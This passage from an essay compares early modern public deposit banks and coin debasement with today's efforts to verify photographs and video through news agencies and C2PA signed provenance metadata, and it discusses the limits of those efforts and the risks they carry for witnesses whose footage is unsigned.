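Nuremberg opened a similar bank in 1621, and it failed. It accepted small coins of doubtful quality, so its deposits were as uncertain as the money in circulation. The city also broke its own rules by borrowing from the bank. By 1623 those loans made up almost a third of the bank's assets, and later officials took so much that the bank sometimes could not repay its depositors.

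### Why it matters that everyone knows

Schnabel and Shin built a model to explain how these banks could revive trade. It has two regions whose coins vary in quality. Some merchants know the average quality of their own region's coins, but nobody knows the average quality of the other region's. A cloth seller therefore worries about eager foreign buyers, because those with the poorest coins are the most eager to spend them.

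Suppose the seller's cloth is worth 60 to her, and twenty foreign buyers each offer coins with a face value of 100. Ten of them know that their coins are really worth only 40. The other ten are honest and do not know what their coins are worth, but the average is 90. If all twenty come to market, she receives 65 on average, so she sells. But she cannot tell the buyers apart, so she treats them all with suspicion. If five of the honest buyers then decide that the journey is no longer worthwhile, the average falls to about 57, which is less than the cloth is worth to her, and she stops selling. Adverse selection has then ended trade for all twenty buyers, including the honest ones.

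Settling payments through a bank prevents this even if the coins in its vault are imperfect. If the coins behind each 100 of bank money might be worth 70 or 90, and nobody outside the bank knows which, buyer and seller both value that 100 at 80. Neither can cheat the other, so both can safely go to market, and each trader who returns makes the trip more worthwhile for the others.

The traders also need to know that others will use the bank. Schnabel and Shin compare three ways of telling a group that conditions are right for acting together. If each person receives a private email, nobody knows who else has been told. If the email lists the recipients, each person knows that the others received it, but not whether they read it. In a meeting, everyone hears the announcement and sees the others hear it. The meeting creates what economists call common knowledge, where everyone knows something,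 knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A public bank with compulsory settlement gave merchants something close to common knowledge that others would use it.

Scholars disagree about how much the banks did to end the crisis. The historian J. G. van Dillen judged that the Bank of Amsterdam failed to improve the coinage, since debasement continued. Schnabel and Shin reply that bank money served only wholesale trade, and that Amsterdam and Hamburg suffered much less debasement than places without a public bank. This comparison is weak evidence, because both cities depended on trade, and their governments shared the merchants' interest in sound money and had less use for seigniorage than a prince did. The inflation also ended in regions that had no bank, after people refused the coins. It is clearer that the banks protected large payments than that they rescued the money used by craftsmen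 and farmers.

### News agencies as deposit banks

Like a deposit bank, a news agency checks something once so that others don't have to. Hundreds of newspapers can print a photograph that the agency has checked. An archive does something similar when it records who has held a document since it arrived.

The comparison also suggests how such institutions fail. Nuremberg's bank lost its credibility by accepting coins it had not tested properly and by letting its owner take from the vault. A news agency would lose credibility by passing on unchecked footage or by publishing whatever its government wanted. The benefits also may not reach everybody. Only local merchants could open accounts at Amsterdam and Hamburg, while other people went on using poor coins. Likewise, people who pay for a newspaper may be well protected from fakes while those who rely on free video feeds are not.

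Checking records is harder than assaying coins, because each video needs its own investigation, which may end without an answer. The bank in the model also relied on everyone accepting the same standard, but readers on opposite sides of a conflict often trust different outlets, as the comments on the Sudanese recording showed.

That last difference matters mainly when people have to act together on the same facts, for example when the losing side in an election has to accept the count. A merchant accepted bank money only because others would take it from him, but a reader can learn whether a bridge has collapsed from an agency she trusts, even if her neighbours trust a different one.

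### Signed records

Technology companies have tried to create a standard that does not depend on any one agency. The best-known attempt comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, explains how the standard works.

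When someone makes a picture, the camera or software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the device, then adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can make. Anyone can check the signature against the matching public key and a list of trusted signers. Editing software can add a new signed entry for each change, so the file carries a record of its origin and edits.

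Adobe has built this into Photoshop. The company Truepic worked with the chipmaker Qualcomm on phones that sign a photograph as they take it, and Google announced in 2024 that its search engine would show the information. The EU's code of practice should spread the practice among AI companies, because it asks signatories to combine digitally signed metadata with other marks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). (Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound.)

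The system is weakest between the camera and the viewer. In a study finished in October 2025, Fritz found that many social networks and picture hosts removed the metadata, either to protect privacy or to save space. A C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture it describes. The new law does not directly solve this problem, because Article 50 imposes duties on those who supply AI systems or use them professionally, and a platform that only hosts other people's files does neither. A news photograph signed by the camera may therefore reach most of its viewers without a valid signature.

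### A sealed sack of coins

Even an intact C2PA signature proves less than an assay, which tested the metal itself. C2PA does not require anyone to check that the details are true before signing them, so a false statement can carry a valid signature. The seal that the Leipzig mint put on its sacks of coins had the same limit, since it showed who had sent the coins but not whether the silver was good. A signature would not have exposed the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, or a picture that someone made by photographing an AI image on a screen.

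Supporters can reply that origin is still worth knowing. A copied *Washington Post* page could not carry the newspaper's signature, so Doppelganger would have had more trouble fooling readers whose software checked for one. A signature also makes it harder for a politician to disown a recording his own office released. Both benefits depend on signers keeping their keys safe. Prussian contractors struck bad coins with captured Saxon dies, and a thief could similarly sign fakes with a stolen key. According to Fritz, C2PA's rules make this worse by accepting signatures from expired or revoked certificates.

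The more troubling objection is that if viewers learn to expect signatures, they may dismiss honest recordings that have none. Some people's phones are too old to add one. Others remove the metadata because it could reveal where they were when they filmed soldiers or police. Small publishers may struggle to afford a signing certificate.

The harm depends on how common signatures become. Suppose no fakes carry a trusted signature. If 2 percent of genuine videos reach viewers with one, an unsigned video is almost as credible as before. If 95 percent do, the likelihood ratio of an unsigned video falls to a twentieth of its earlier value, because only 5 percent of genuine videos are unsigned. The ratio for the film of the minister taking a bribe, which was 80 when fakes were rare, would fall to 4, the same drop that cheap fakes caused. For now, platforms that remove metadata protect witnesses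 whose videos are unsigned from this effect, since viewers cannot infer much from a missing signature.

Unsigned recordings of the same event can still support one another, but this does not help the only witness to a beating. The deposit banks offer a better precedent, because they tested coins whose history they did not know. Similarly, Fritz points out that a news organisation can sign a picture when it publishes it, even if nobody signed it earlier, and so vouch for it from then on. The witness needs no special phone and can remain anonymous to the public.

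Someone with a video of a bombing needs a newsroom that has time to investigate it, and Operation Overload shows how an attacker can use up that time by filling journalists' inboxes with fakes. Delay is also a bigger problem for video than it was for coins. A coin that passed its assay could back payments for years, but footage of a bombing matters most on the first day, before anyone has finished checking it.
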